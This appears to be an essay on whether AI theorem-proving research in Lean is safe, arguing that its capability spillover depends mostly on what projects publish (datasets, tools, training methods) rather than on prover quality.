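Some people interested in AI safety see theorem proving as a relatively safe use of powerful AI, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) proposes having AI systems write software together with proofs that it meets a specification. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an extreme version, a system that only tells people whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. He thought people might be able to build it safely, but he couldn't see how to use it to prevent a catastrophe.

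Those arguments concern what a finished prover can do, not spillover from the research behind it. Even if a prover can output only checked proofs, its developers may have trained it with a new algorithm, and once somebody publishes that algorithm, others can use it just as well on other tasks.

The argument for containment in the second sense is that Lean rewards teach skills of little use elsewhere, such as remembering lemma names, and that specialised provers have shown no clear gain outside Lean. This argument was more convincing when provers only wrote whole proofs in one go. The strongest systems now include general coding agents and general-purpose models that break problems into parts, store results and repair their own errors. Those skills are also useful in ordinary software development, so work on a Lean agent is harder to separate from work on agents in general.

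### What one more prover project adds

Large developers already train on math at scale, so the relevant question is how much a further prover project would add. Suppose a model scores 50 on a coding test before any math training. Training on Lean alone raises the score to 54, ordinary math training raises it to 58, and the two together raise it to 59. Researchers could correctly report a transfer of 4 points from Lean, but a developer that already trains on ordinary math would gain only 1 point. Every transfer figure in the research on small open models is measured like the 4-point gain, against a starting model without the training, so these figures probably overstate what a new project would add.

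A small project's contribution looks even smaller next to the training mixtures that companies actually use. Meituan's supervised data included several hundred thousand math and science problems with checkable answers, and NVIDIA's included more than 7 million examples of all kinds. A university group that trains a 7B prover on 10,000 theorems and never releases it adds practically nothing to general capability.

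A project's effect on general capability probably depends more on what it publishes than on how good its prover is. A new proof of a hard theorem is useful mainly to mathematicians. A large set of correctly translated theorems, or a fast and reliable Lean server, makes it easier for others to train general-purpose models on proofs. Developers do use such work, as Meituan did with earlier provers' tools. A better general training algorithm would have the widest effect, because developers could use it on every subject they train on. Researchers worried about spillover could publish their proofs and withhold a new training method, although that would make it harder for others to check their results.
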